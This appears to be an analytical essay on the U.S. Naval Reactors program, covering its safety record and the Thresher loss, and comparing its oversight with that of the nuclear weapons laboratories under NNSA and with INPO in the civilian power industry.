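The United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear submarines in November 2025 and promised to help find fuel for them, but has not agreed to sell reactors or share designs. South Korea's procurement committee approved the project a year later. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project*, South Korea will supply its own reactor and hopes to have the first submarine in service in the late 2030s. It is considering fuel enriched to less than 20 percent, well below the level in American naval cores.

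South Korea's talks with Washington about its nuclear submarine project have stalled since June 2026. Bahk (2026), in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, reports that Seoul wants a separate military nuclear agreement because its existing one covers only civilian uses. Congress may object. Four Democratic senators warned President Trump in a January letter that the project could undermine nonproliferation policy (Korea JoongAng Daily, *South Korea's nuclear submarine plan faces new hurdles*), and Democrats have since won majorities in Congress.

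South Korea has also begun talks with the IAEA. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that South Korea plans to make the submarine fuel at home from imported uranium but has not named a supplier. China argued in November that all the agency's members should decide how to monitor the fuel, and the United States replied that the agency already had authority to negotiate the terms. If the United States supplies only uranium, Naval Reactors may have little say over the reactor, though it would have no obvious reason to share its methods.

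### What the two allies received

| | Britain, under the 1958 agreement | Australia, under AUKUS |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One plant, spare parts and cores for ten years | At least three complete submarines, and later reactor units for SSN-AUKUS |
| Design knowledge | Enough to design and build its own plants | What the suppliers choose to share, but nothing important to enriching or reprocessing uranium |
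| Operating standards | Information on operation and safety | American schools, service aboard American submarines and shipyard training |
| Main restriction | No transfer to other countries without consent | No refueling, fuel production or alteration of the nuclear material |

Britain got less hardware than Australia is getting but became far more independent, because it already had the industry to use the design information and could make its own fuel. Australia is also getting much more training, but the terms keep it dependent on its suppliers for fuel.

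Neither arrangement created a jointly run Naval Reactors. Under AUKUS, each of the three governments decides for itself whether releasing its technology would be an unreasonable risk. Naval Reactors still approves the designs of American plants, and Britain approves its own. These cases show that one government can pass on reactors and much of the way it works to another, but not that several governments could run one office and agree on when to reject a design.

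### Complaints about dependence

Malcolm Turnbull, a former Australian prime minister, has argued since 2021 that Australia will not have full control of submarines it cannot maintain without American help. Naval Reactors answers that they will be "sovereign Australian warships" that Australia will operate and maintain itself. Both are partly right, because Australia will command the submarines but rely on the United States for parts and expertise, probably for decades.

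Britain learned the risk of this kind of reliance in November 1962, when the United States canceled Skybolt, a missile that Britain had based its plans for a nuclear deterrent on. The decision angered the British public, and Kennedy offered Polaris as a replacement.

The American case for keeping control of the technology still rests on Rickover's two arguments, secrecy and safety. A leak could help an enemy find or copy American submarines. A reactor accident aboard an ally's ship could lead foreign ports to turn American ships away.

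These are good reasons for sealed reactors and strict training, but they do not address Australia's worry that the submarines may not arrive. Under a 2023 American law, the president must certify before each transfer that it will not weaken the United States' undersea forces. A future president could therefore refuse a sale because the US Navy is short of submarines, even if Australia has met every safety and secrecy requirement.

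## Judging the safety record

American nuclear-powered ships can visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies, largely because other governments believe the ships are safe. In December 2024, after more than 7,600 reactor-years, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program said there had "never been a reactor accident" in its history and that no release of radioactivity had harmed people or the environment. An earlier edition from Naval Reactors (2021) gave 7,100 reactor-years, so the total grows by roughly 100 a year and should now be close to 7,800.

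The program's safety claim is narrower than it sounds. The program does not define "reactor accident", but GAO (1991), in a review of the laboratories, counted an accident as significant if it degraded the reactor's fuel. That threshold is sensible because the fuel holds nearly all the dangerous material, but a plant can leak, expose a worker or contaminate the ground without damaging its fuel. The program also claims only that no release of radioactivity did harm, not that none occurred.

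### Leaks, doses and contaminated ground

The naval nuclear program has had radiological incidents. In 2008, for example, the Navy disclosed that the submarine Houston had been leaking slightly radioactive water for about two years, during which it visited Japan, Guam and Hawaii. The Navy put the total radioactivity released at less than half a millionth of a curie, far too little to hurt anyone. It is more worrying that a leak from a reactor plant went unnoticed for that long.

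Routine releases are also small. Mueller and colleagues report that ships, bases and shipyards discharged less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity into all harbors in 2025. The harbor water that one submarine displaces naturally contains more. (This figure leaves out tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that emits no gamma rays.)

The program says that nobody has ever exceeded the annual federal radiation limit "in effect at the time", and that nobody has received more than 5 rem in a year since 1968. The wording suggests that some people received more than that before then, when federal rules allowed it. The average operator now gets less than a tenth of the radiation that an average American gets from natural and medical sources. Yale, New York University and Johns Hopkins have studied submariners and shipyard workers. The most recent study, in 2022, covered more than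 370,000 shipyard workers. According to the program, the studies found no cancer risk linked to radiation.

The laboratory sites have a worse history. The Atomic Energy Commission's research on plutonium separation at Knolls from 1950 to 1954 contaminated two buildings, and drums of radioactive sludge leaked into the soil. Workers later removed 1,074 cubic yards of soil from one storage area. According to GAO, the Commission did this research before Naval Reactors was involved with the site. In 2010, during the cleanup, a Department of Energy contractor spread contamination by demolishing one of the buildings in the open air.

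The naval laboratories also caused pollution. Until 1978, Knolls and its Kesselring site buried acids, solvents and other chemicals in landfills. At Bettis, a solvent in the groundwater exceeded drinking-water standards, though nobody nearby drank the water, and a small amount of radioactivity moved off the site. Pennsylvania issued Bettis a notice of violation in July 1990 over groundwater pollution from old waste. The Idaho site listed 68 places that might be hazardous, of which 38 needed no action.

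### What 7,600 reactor-years can prove

A program that has had no accidents may still carry some risk of one. If accidents happen at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per reactor-year, the chance of having none in *n* reactor-years is e^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. For the program's 7,600 reactor-years, that corresponds to a rate of 3/7,600, or about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years. At any higher rate, the program would have had less than a 5 percent chance of having no accidents.

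This is an upper bound, and the true rate could be much lower. But with 97 reactors, a rate that high would mean an accident every 26 years on average. American regulators commonly aim for no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The program would need 30,000 accident-free reactor-years to show from its record alone that naval reactors meet that goal, and today's fleet would take about 230 more years to reach that total.

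The calculation also assumes that every reactor-year carries the same risk, which is untrue. A 1953 prototype and a Virginia-class submarine today have very different designs and crews. The program's total grows by about one reactor-year per reactor each year, so it seems to include time in port with the reactor shut down. Finally, the calculation assumes that the public would have heard about any accident.

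Civilian power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, including about 5,000 in the United States. Whether the Navy's record is clearly better depends on which civilian accidents count. If naval and civilian reactors were equally risky, so that the known accidents fell at random across all their reactor-years, the Navy would have had the following chances of avoiding them all by luck.

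| Civilian accidents counted | Number | Chance that none would be naval |
|---|---|---|
| United States: Three Mile Island | 1 | 40% |
| United States: Three Mile Island and the Fermi reactor near Detroit | 2 | 16% |
| World: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima | 5 | 20% |
| World: the same five plus lesser cases of melted fuel | About 10 | 4% |

GAO's definition fits the last row best, since it covers damaged fuel even if little radioactivity escapes. By that row's count, the Navy's record is probably better than luck alone would explain, but by the other rows' counts, luck remains a reasonable explanation. The third row also overstates the evidence against luck, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting them as one accident raises the chance of matching the Navy's record by luck from 20 to 38 percent.

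### Thresher

The sinking of the submarine Thresher, the worst disaster aboard an American nuclear-powered ship, does not count as a reactor accident. The Thresher sank on April 10, 1963, about 220 miles off Cape Cod, during a deep-dive test after nine months in the Portsmouth shipyard, killing all 129 men aboard. A Navy court of inquiry heard 120 witnesses, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, and concluded that a pipe had most probably failed and flooded the engine room.

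Later analysts have argued that an electrical failure came first. USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* bases this on underwater sound recordings. A team of volunteers writing for the U.S. Naval Institute used the court's declassified testimony to describe much of the rest. Put together, the likely sequence is:

1. After two minutes of unsteady electrical supply, one of the submarine's main electrical circuits failed at 9:11 a.m.
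2. The pumps that moved water through the reactor stopped, so the reactor shut down automatically.
3. Following the standard procedure, the crew shut off steam to the engine room. The submarine lost its main engines and most of its electricity.
4. Thresher was heavier than the water it displaced, perhaps because of a leak, and began to sink.
5. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. The air cooled as it expanded, and ice probably blocked strainers in the air lines, as it did when the Navy tested a sister ship.
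6. The submarine sank until the sea crushed its hull.

The main evidence against early flooding comes from a listening station 30 nautical miles away. It picked up the pumps and the attempts to clear the ballast tanks, but no flooding, according to another U.S. Naval Institute article. Naval Reactors, which was not a neutral party because the pumps were part of its plant, said the recordings were inconclusive about whether the pumps had stopped. The article also alleges that two officers, "likely acting as agents for Naval Reactors", tried to intimidate the Navy's sound analyst into testifying that the pumps had only slowed down. The word "likely" suggests the author could not prove who sent them.

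The shutdown procedure seems to have protected the reactor but put the submarine at greater risk. Drawing steam from a reactor after it shuts down cools it quickly, which can strain the metal. But the fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, and Rickover testified that this heat, together with the heat already in the plant, could make enough steam to drive a submarine to the surface. Naval Reactors had written an emergency procedure for doing so. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Rickover had authorized it for the missile submarine George Washington but not for others. Nothing released so far explains why. The Navy approved the procedure for general use only after Thresher sank.

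Rickover had also agreed in 1961 that Thresher should run its reactor pumps at high speed during deep dives, so that it could accelerate quickly in an emergency. The Navy kept this policy for the fatal dive. At high speed, the pumps needed power from the steam-driven generators. If they had been running at low speed, they could have used the battery, and a generator failure would not necessarily have shut down the reactor.

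Much else went wrong outside Rickover's control. He had called the original 1961 dive plan unsafe and had it slowed down. The new captain and his deputy wrote the 1963 plan without any experience with deep-diving submarines, and no senior officer reviewed it. In a drill at the pier, the crew took 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak. The shipyard had a new ultrasonic test for brazed pipe joints but, to avoid delay, used it on only 145 of more than 3,000 older joints. About 14 percent of those tested were substandard.

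In July 1963 Rickover told Congress that the Navy should blame its whole approach to designing, building and inspecting submarines, rather than one bad joint. This was a good point, but it also drew attention away from his own shutdown procedure. He may also have contributed to the crew's inexperience. The Navy's personnel chief, Vice Admiral William Smedberg, testified that Rickover had caused a shortage of experienced officers by accepting too few submarine captains and deputies into the nuclear program, though Smedberg respected his reasons for being selective.

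The Navy then created SubSafe, a quality program that sets standards for materials, workmanship and procedures in every system exposed to sea pressure or needed to recover from flooding. The Navy has lost one more nuclear submarine since, Scorpion, which sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, before it had received all its SubSafe work. Investigators still disagree about the cause, and there is no good evidence of a reactor accident.

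USNI News' *Newly Declassified Report Shows How Rickover Worked to Explain Radiation Risk* (2022) describes how Rickover assured the public after the loss of Thresher that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or a major radiation leak. He seems to have been right, since the Navy has periodically sampled the wrecks of Thresher and Scorpion and found no sign that fuel has escaped. The claim that there has never been a reactor accident can therefore be true even though a reactor shutdown probably contributed to the deaths of the 129 people aboard Thresher.

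### Who checks the checker

Most of the evidence for the safety record comes from the program itself. Its staff write the annual reports on radioactive waste and on workers' doses at the Department of Energy sites. They also write *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026), which covers workers' doses in the fleet and at shipyards. Admiral Houston approves these reports, which help the public judge his performance.

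The program is exempt from review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at other Energy Department sites, but the Environmental Protection Agency and the states inspect the laboratories. Government surveys of harbors have found no discernible effect from the ships.

Naval Reactors often asks the Commission to review its designs, and it has made changes as a result. In one case the Commission worried about how much radiation a prototype might release in an accident, and Naval Reactors ordered modifications. An accident at another prototype, in Idaho, could have exceeded the dose limits at the site boundary, but the Commission accepted the prototype because almost nobody lived nearby. These reviews are useful, but Naval Reactors can choose not to ask for one.

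Workers' complaints led to the most thorough outside review. In 1980, two former instructors at the Windsor prototype in Connecticut made 17 allegations, including leaks of radioactive water and exposure to asbestos dust, and GAO (1980) examined them. Further allegations, mainly about Knolls, prompted a House subcommittee chairman to request a broader study in 1989. GAO's investigators wrote to more than 4,000 Knolls and subcontractor employees, inviting them to get in touch outside working hours to report problems. The investigators had full access to the program's information, and their own nuclear engineer studied the reactor designs.

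GAO found no basis for the claim that the sites were unsafe. One of its officials called Naval Reactors "a positive program in DOE" in testimony that April, according to a summary. But the workers' complaints about asbestos had merit. For three months in 1986, Navy personnel removing asbestos under Knolls' direction worked in air that contained more of it than federal limits allowed. A Naval Reactors board blamed basic weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work.

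GAO's investigators also read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports from the prototypes. Most described small matters such as blown fuses or loose wires. One classified report described an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine. The 12,000 reports work out to about one per reactor per week, which suggests that staff routinely reported minor mistakes. Naval Reactors did less well on secrecy. The investigators questioned the classification of 11 documents, and Naval Reactors agreed that six should not have been classified. None of the 11 hid a safety problem, but GAO thought that secrecy had added to public mistrust.

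GAO's review covered only land-based reactors, which had a total of 247 reactor-years. If these were the whole record, the 95 percent upper bound on the accident rate would be one per 82 reactor-years instead of one per 2,500. The rest of the evidence comes from ships, whose incident reports GAO did not examine.

Later cases showed that people in the program sometimes falsified their work. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped required checks of the reactor's water chemistry and faked the records. In February 2014 an instructor at the Charleston training unit reported that a colleague had offered him the answers to a qualification exam. Investigators found that cheating had gone on there for at least seven years, and the Navy moved to discharge at least 34 sailors.

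The cheating is serious evidence against the program's inspections, although it did not damage a reactor. Seven years of audits missed it, and it came out because one person refused to take part. The cheaters were experienced sailors who taught new operators, and the exams were supposed to establish that these instructors were competent.

### Explaining the record

In his article for the American Nuclear Society, Houston attributes the program's safety record to simple and conservative designs, thorough testing, written procedures, continuous oversight and leaders who understand their plants. The investigators who examined the loss of the space shuttle Columbia also admired the program. But several other explanations fit the record too.

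One reason for the safety record is that naval reactors are small. GAO noted that the seven working prototypes together had less power than one typical commercial reactor and seldom ran at full power during training. A large power station makes about 3,000 megawatts of heat, and just after shutdown its fuel still gives off about 200 megawatts. If cooling fails, this heat can melt the core. A smaller reactor produces much less heat that must be removed after shutdown. Standardization also helps, because engineers who find a fault on one submarine can correct it on dozens of others.

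Small reactors have had fatal accidents. The Soviet submarine K-19 lost its reactor coolant in 1961, and eight men died of radiation within weeks. A reactor on another Soviet submarine, K-431, exploded during refueling in 1985 and killed ten. In Idaho in 1961, a small US Army reactor called SL-1 exploded and killed three men after one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand. Naval Reactors requires its reactors to shut down safely even with one rod stuck out of the core, so conservative design probably deserves a good share of the credit for its safety record.

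Training is harder to assess, because the program has never run its reactors with badly trained crews for comparison. Navy training was not enough at Three Mile Island, where all four operators in the control room when the accident began had come from the nuclear Navy. They cut back the emergency cooling water because they thought the system was too full. They were running a different kind of plant with misleading instruments, so the accident is weak evidence of how they would have done on a submarine. But it suggests that the Navy's training works best with the Navy's designs and procedures.

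The program also spends heavily on safety. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes $194.6 million for regulation, compliance and protection at the laboratories, about 8 percent of the program's total request. A utility would have to recover such costs from its customers.

Secrecy could hide minor fuel damage but probably not a disaster, since other countries could detect a large release. Britain had minor damage of this kind in a prototype reactor in Scotland. In January 2012 its Navy found radioactivity in the reactor's cooling water, which came from a tiny breach in the metal around the fuel. The government did not tell Parliament until March 2014. A similar fault in an American reactor might also stay secret, and the program might not call it an accident.

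The importance of central control is the hardest to judge. Britain oversees its own naval reactors, which descend from American technology, and it has also had no known meltdown at sea, though it has much less experience. So a navy may be able to borrow the design and the training without an office exactly like Rickover's. Still, central control made the other precautions easier, because Rickover could reject a cheap design or insist on a costly repair without first persuading several other officials. It also meant that when he did not extend the emergency propulsion procedure to submarines like Thresher, no other office could approve it.

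## Comparing the oversight of the nuclear weapons laboratories

The Department of Energy oversees its nuclear weapons laboratories very differently from its naval ones, so comparing them is another way to judge how much central control matters. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design the country's nuclear weapons. Contractors run them, as they do the naval laboratories, Bettis and Knolls. Both groups have been part of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) since 2000.

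This comparison is close to a natural experiment, in which similar groups get different treatment without a researcher arranging it. But Naval Reactors kept its old powers when it joined NNSA, and its laboratories do different work from the weapons laboratories. If the weapons laboratories have done worse, the cause could be either the oversight or the work.

### Many overseers, little technical direction

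The weapons laboratories have always had plenty of overseers. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a group of outside advisers, studied them that spring at President Clinton's request. Sandia, one of the laboratories, answered to a local federal office of about 55 people, which answered to a regional office in Albuquerque with about 1,300. Several headquarters offices in Washington also monitored Sandia's contracts. For security alone, Sandia had been accountable to nine organizations. When the board asked senior officials whom they reported to, they usually answered, "It depends."

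In 1980, the Albuquerque office, which also oversaw Los Alamos and other sites, had more than three times as many people as Rickover's Washington office. But the Albuquerque staff mostly checked whether the laboratories followed rules on safety, security and spending, and left technical judgments to them. The board pointed out that administrators who only vaguely understand a research project can hardly tell which rules burden it unreasonably.

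NNSA abolished the regional layer in 2002, but compliance checks continued. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) found excessive and uncoordinated audits, inspections, site visits and requests for data. Nobody had systematically weighed their value against the burden.

NNSA also grades its contractors and bases their award fee on the grade. Norman Augustine testified that at one laboratory, 80 percent of this fee depended on matters outside the main mission (House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel*, 2015). He agreed that those matters were very important. But a contractor will naturally put its best managers on whatever earns the fee. Naval Reactors, by contrast, sets the fee in advance and tells the contractor what to do.

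The weapons contractors also have a formal say in how the government oversees them. Under the U.S. Code, the directors of the laboratories and plants sit on a council that can recommend changes in NNSA's management. The agency's administrator or the Secretary of Energy must answer within 60 days and give reasons. Executive Order 12344 does not create such a council for Bettis and Knolls.

### The security scandal of 1999

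In 1995 an American intelligence agency obtained a Chinese document that described seven American warheads in varying detail. By early 1999 the suspicion that China had stolen secrets from the weapons laboratories was a public scandal. Warren Rudman, a former senator, led the advisory board's inquiry, which interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months. The board concluded that the Department of Energy had the worst record on secrecy its members had ever encountered. Among its findings:

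- Foreign nationals on temporary assignment sometimes supervised laboratory employees who had security clearances.
- The laboratories periodically declared thousands of classified documents lost.
- One laboratory, told to monitor outgoing email for leaks, read the messages but did not check the attached files.
- An employee could still copy weapons secrets onto a tape and walk out with it, even after the laboratories had shut down their computers for weeks to improve security.

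Clinton had ordered reforms in February 1998, but the Department took more than a year to send the laboratories a plan for carrying them out. According to the board, officials had learned to defeat reforms by waiting for the reformers to leave. The Department had had nine Secretaries in 22 years, and the changes proposed under one of them, Admiral James Watkins, had mostly disappeared under the next administration.

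The board had shown that spying at the laboratories would have been easy, but it could not show how much had happened. It was more cautious about how much China had learned from the laboratories. Other parts of the government and private contractors had also had the warhead information for more than a decade, so the leak could have come from them.

Its report is also poor evidence that Naval Reactors kept secrets better. The investigators visited the three weapons laboratories and two production plants, but not Bettis or Knolls. They listed Naval Reactors in a budget table, at $0.7 billion out of roughly $6 billion for weapons-related work. The agencies they named as models included NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, but not Naval Reactors. The omission is odd, because Naval Reactors belonged to the same department and already had much of what they recommended.

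The board wanted a separate weapons agency, either largely self-governing within the Department or fully independent. The agency's director would serve at least five years, and only the president could remove him. The board also wanted contractors to keep running the laboratories because this helped attract good scientists. Congress took the milder option by creating NNSA inside the Department, but did not give its administrator a fixed term.

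### The verdict of 2014

Fourteen years later, a panel created by Congress judged that this arrangement had failed. Augustine and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led the panel and presented interim findings to a House subcommittee in March 2014. The Department had kept offices that duplicated NNSA's, so too many people could stop work. Mies thought making NNSA only partly independent might have worsened the confusion.

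In the same testimony, Augustine said that Naval Reactors, which belongs to the same agency as the weapons laboratories, "continues to provide world-class performance". The agency's poor organization therefore cannot by itself explain the laboratories' troubles, though they lacked the legal protection that Naval Reactors had.

Of the panel's two chairmen, Mies had spent his career in nuclear submarines, and Augustine had headed the company that ran both Knolls and Sandia. Another member, the former congresswoman Heather Wilson, had received nearly $450,000 from contractors at four nuclear sites, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Advisory panel tells Congress nuclear weapons complex too big and too old* (2014). Some officials concluded that Sandia had hired her to lobby for an extension of its contract, which she denied. These connections are a reason for some caution about the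 panel's findings, because it criticized the government's oversight heavily and faulted the contractors mostly for failing to hire top managers.

The panel's best example was a break-in at Y-12, a Tennessee plant that handles uranium for weapons. In 2012 three protesters got into the site and set off alarms. The guards had become complacent after many false alarms and responded badly. About 100 people were overseeing Y-12 at the time, and inspectors had earlier called it a model of good security. The government fired the contractor, but as far as Augustine could find out, it either transferred the federal overseers to similar jobs or took no action against them.

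NNSA was also bad at managing construction. Representative Trent Franks, a Republican critic of the Obama administration, told the hearing that NNSA had spent about $1 billion on a plutonium facility in New Mexico and more than $1.2 billion on a uranium facility in Tennessee without building either. Three warhead programs were two to five years late. Augustine agreed that there were many examples of poor management. Mies blamed weak cost estimates, too little comparison of alternatives before committing to a project, and too few good program managers. John Harvey, a former Pentagon official, made a similar complaint about NNSA's federal staff in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 12*.

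In 1999 the advisory board had wanted to protect the laboratories from the Energy Department. The panel's final report recommended nearly the opposite, that the Department take more interest in them. According to the Arms Control Association, the panel proposed an Office of Nuclear Security within the Department, under a secretary who understood the work and took responsibility for it. The director of Naval Reactors has some protection from the Department and some of its attention, since he controls his own program and can go directly to the secretary.

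NNSA still exists, and the National Academies credited it with several steps toward reform since 2014, but its job has also grown. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* counted seven warhead modernization programs in 2024, while the agency was also rebuilding its production sites. *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), published by CGSR, a research center at Livermore, argues that the government reshaped the complex after the Cold War to maintain existing weapons and never renewed it to produce new ones at scale. If so, better oversight alone would not put the warhead programs back on schedule.

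### The two systems compared

| | Naval Reactors | Weapons laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | One director for design, safety, training and disposal | NNSA, other Energy Department offices and federal field offices share responsibility |
| Term of office | Eight years | No fixed term for NNSA's administrator |
| Federal technical staff | Engineers trained to judge designs | Stronger on rules and contracts, with the best weapons experts at the laboratories |
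| Mission | Propulsion plants for warships | Warheads, nonproliferation, help for intelligence agencies and general science |
| Customer | The Navy, where the director also holds a post | Mainly the Defense Department, which must agree on plans with NNSA |
| Funding | One Energy Department program, plus money from the Navy | Many separate budget lines |

The difference in leadership affects safety as well as speed. Augustine complained that separate staff offices had taken over safety, security and environmental protection from the managers who produced the weapons. Because of this separation, disagreements at the weapons sites had to go to the top, and decisions took a very long time. Augustine wanted one manager to be responsible for all of it, as the director of Naval Reactors is.

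Terms of office differ less in practice than on paper. Since 2000, Naval Reactors has had five directors and NNSA has had seven confirmed administrators. Admiral John Richardson left Naval Reactors after less than three years to become the Navy's top officer. But NNSA has also had long vacancies, and when Augustine and Mies testified, it was still waiting for the Senate to confirm a new administrator. Turnover was even faster in the posts above, where the advisory board found in 1999 that deputy secretaries of energy stayed less than two years on average and under secretaries less than 18 months.

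Having a separate customer causes problems that Naval Reactors mostly avoids. The Nuclear Weapons Council, made up of officials from the Departments of Defense and Energy, approved a long-term plan for the country's warheads. Within a month, according to Augustine, NNSA said it could not carry out the plan. The director of Naval Reactors can also promise too much, but he supervises the laboratories that would do the work.

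The weapons laboratories also lost political attention after the Cold War. Mies (2016) told Congress that nuclear weapons had become "orphans" in both the executive and legislative branches. The Navy, meanwhile, kept ordering nuclear ships. In *National Nuclear Security Administration*, the White House budget office gave Naval Reactors its highest rating, "Effective", partly because the program had "a clear and unique purpose". Part of the credit for the rating therefore belongs to the program's mission, which would have been clear even under a mediocre director.

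### Did Naval Reactors really do better?

The 2014 panel thought both sides had succeeded at the central technical task. Mies assured the subcommittee that the nuclear weapons were still safe, secure and reliable, and he credited the science at the laboratories. The failures he and Augustine described were mostly in security, construction and schedules.

However, the evidence is less direct for the weapons than for the reactors. Crews run naval reactors every day, so they will probably notice a serious design fault. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so weapons designers now rely on computer simulations, smaller experiments and the inspection of aging parts. They could make a mistake that nobody discovers for decades.

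The lack of testing would also make it harder for a headquarters like Rickover's to oversee weapons design. When Naval Reactors overrules a laboratory, later experience may show who was right. A weapons headquarters would seldom learn whether it had been right, so its engineers could become very confident without getting better at judging designs.

Naval Reactors' record on secrecy looks less impressive now than it might have in 1999. In 2021 the FBI arrested Jonathan Toebbe, an engineer in the program who was trying to sell information about Virginia-class reactors. By his own account, he had smuggled documents past security a few pages at a time over several years. The program's own security had not caught him, and the FBI learned about him only because the foreign government he had approached handed over his letter. This one case does not show that the program was as careless as the weapons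 laboratories were.

Naval Reactors' inspections have failed much as those at Y-12 did, with seven years of audits missing the cheating at Charleston. Its new spent fuel handling facility in Idaho has also run late and over its original budget. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise*, the latest review of NNSA's major projects, lists the costs and schedules of Naval Reactors' projects separately, so outsiders do check these projects.

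Naval Reactors has probably still done better than NNSA at delivering what its customer asked for. But its customer mostly asked for improved versions of a machine that already worked, while NNSA was trying to build one-of-a-kind plants for handling plutonium and uranium.

### Which differences come with the mission

The strongest reason not to put an official with Rickover's authority over the weapons laboratories is that the president needs their independent advice. Each year the three laboratory directors report on the condition of the weapons and on whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing. The law requires the Secretaries of Energy and Defense to pass these reports to the president unchanged. An official who had promised the Pentagon a warhead by a certain date would want a favorable report. If he could also order a director to change a technical conclusion, the president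 could put little trust in the report.

Los Alamos and Livermore also review each other's weapons work, which is useful when they can't settle an argument with a test. They need some freedom to disagree with each other and with the government. Mies complained that the partnership between the government and the laboratories had become an adversarial relationship between customer and contractor, which made it harder for the country to benefit from the laboratories' independence.

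The weapons laboratories' mission also includes open-ended science. The advisory board valued foreign visitors and outside research even as it condemned the lax controls on them, because the laboratories needed both to do good science. John Hamre, who led a commission on the subject after the scandal, warned in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the vitality of that science was at risk, partly because of the Department's harsh response. Bettis and Knolls can be more closed because their job is narrower.

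But much of what the reviews criticized had nothing to do with scientific independence. Physicists can speak freely without nine security offices, and checking their email attachments would not bias their judgment of a warhead. The overlapping offices, the poorly aimed fees, the failure to hold federal officials responsible and the lack of a fixed term for NNSA's administrator were all management choices, which the government could change without controlling the laboratories' research.

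The shortage of federal technical staff is partly a choice. NNSA could hire and train more people to judge cost estimates and construction plans, and it could check their judgments without a nuclear test. Training officials to judge warhead designs would be harder because nearly all the experience is at the laboratories. Giving those officials full authority to approve designs would also threaten the independence of the laboratory directors' advice.

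NNSA could therefore copy Naval Reactors' control of security, construction and schedules while leaving the laboratories free to judge the weapons. These responsibilities would sometimes be hard to separate. A laboratory director who says a schedule leaves too little time for experiments may be giving honest scientific advice or making an excuse for a late project, and an official would need to understand the experiments to know which.

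## Attempts to copy the model elsewhere

American electric utilities, the Department of Energy and NASA all tried to borrow from Naval Reactors between 1979 and the mid-2000s, so the nuclear weapons agency would not be the first. All three copied only parts of the program, although Rickover had warned Congress in 1979 against singling out any one part.

### Civilian power after Three Mile Island

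Rickover gave this warning a few months after the Three Mile Island accident, when Congress was asking what the utilities could learn from the Navy. The utilities could hardly have copied his whole office. Dozens of companies owned the country's roughly 70 power reactors, which came from four main manufacturers, and few plants were alike. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the designs but did not develop them or run the plants.

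The accident also showed how little the companies told one another. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. The mistake did little harm because the reactor was at low power and they soon found the open valve. Eighteen months later the operators at Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, had not been told about Davis-Besse. They made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

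The heads of the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, they thought they could deal with regulators and improve their plants better together than separately. INPO's first chief executive was Dennis Wilkinson, the first captain of Nautilus, who had worked closely with Rickover on developing the submarine's reactor, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Honoring Dennis Wilkinson on the 106th anniversary of his birth*. The Naval Submarine League reports that Zack Pate, who led INPO later, had commanded nuclear submarines and served as Rickover's special assistant.

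INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes people on loan from other utilities, who watch the staff at work and compare what they see with the industry's best practice, which is usually stricter than the law. If reviewers find a large enough gap, they write it up as an area for improvement, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). The borrowed reviewers take what they have learned back to their own plants. Between visits, INPO also monitors equipment, power output and mishaps. It grades each plant from 1, the best, to 4.

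INPO cannot fine a utility or shut down a reactor, but a bad grade can make a utility's insurance more expensive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. It covers plant damage and the cost of replacement electricity during long shutdowns. Embarrassment may have mattered more. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO's head showed the utilities' chief executives one another's grades at a closed meeting. The title refers to the executives' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

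A company could still ignore INPO for years. INPO repeatedly criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant's owner did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. Pate then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and its top executives soon left. Rickover could have barred those operators from his reactors on his own authority.

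American plants improved greatly over INPO's first 20 years. The figures below are approximate averages from government and industry statistics. The radiation figure is the total dose for all workers at a reactor.

| | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum possible output | 56% | 66% | 88% |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor, per year of running | About 7 | Under 2 | Under 1 |
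| Workers' combined yearly dose per reactor, in person-rem | 790 | 330 | 120 |

Shutdowns and doses fell mostly in the 1980s, when INPO was new and pressing plants to train staff better and learn from each other's mishaps. Its influence is harder to see in electricity output, which improved mostly in the 1990s. By then several states were opening their electricity markets to competition, and some of the worst plants had closed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also tightened its rules after the accident. Every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare its members with plants that stayed out.

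INPO's reviews also missed at least one very dangerous fault, which government inspectors missed too. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve, found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water.

### Watkins at the Department of Energy

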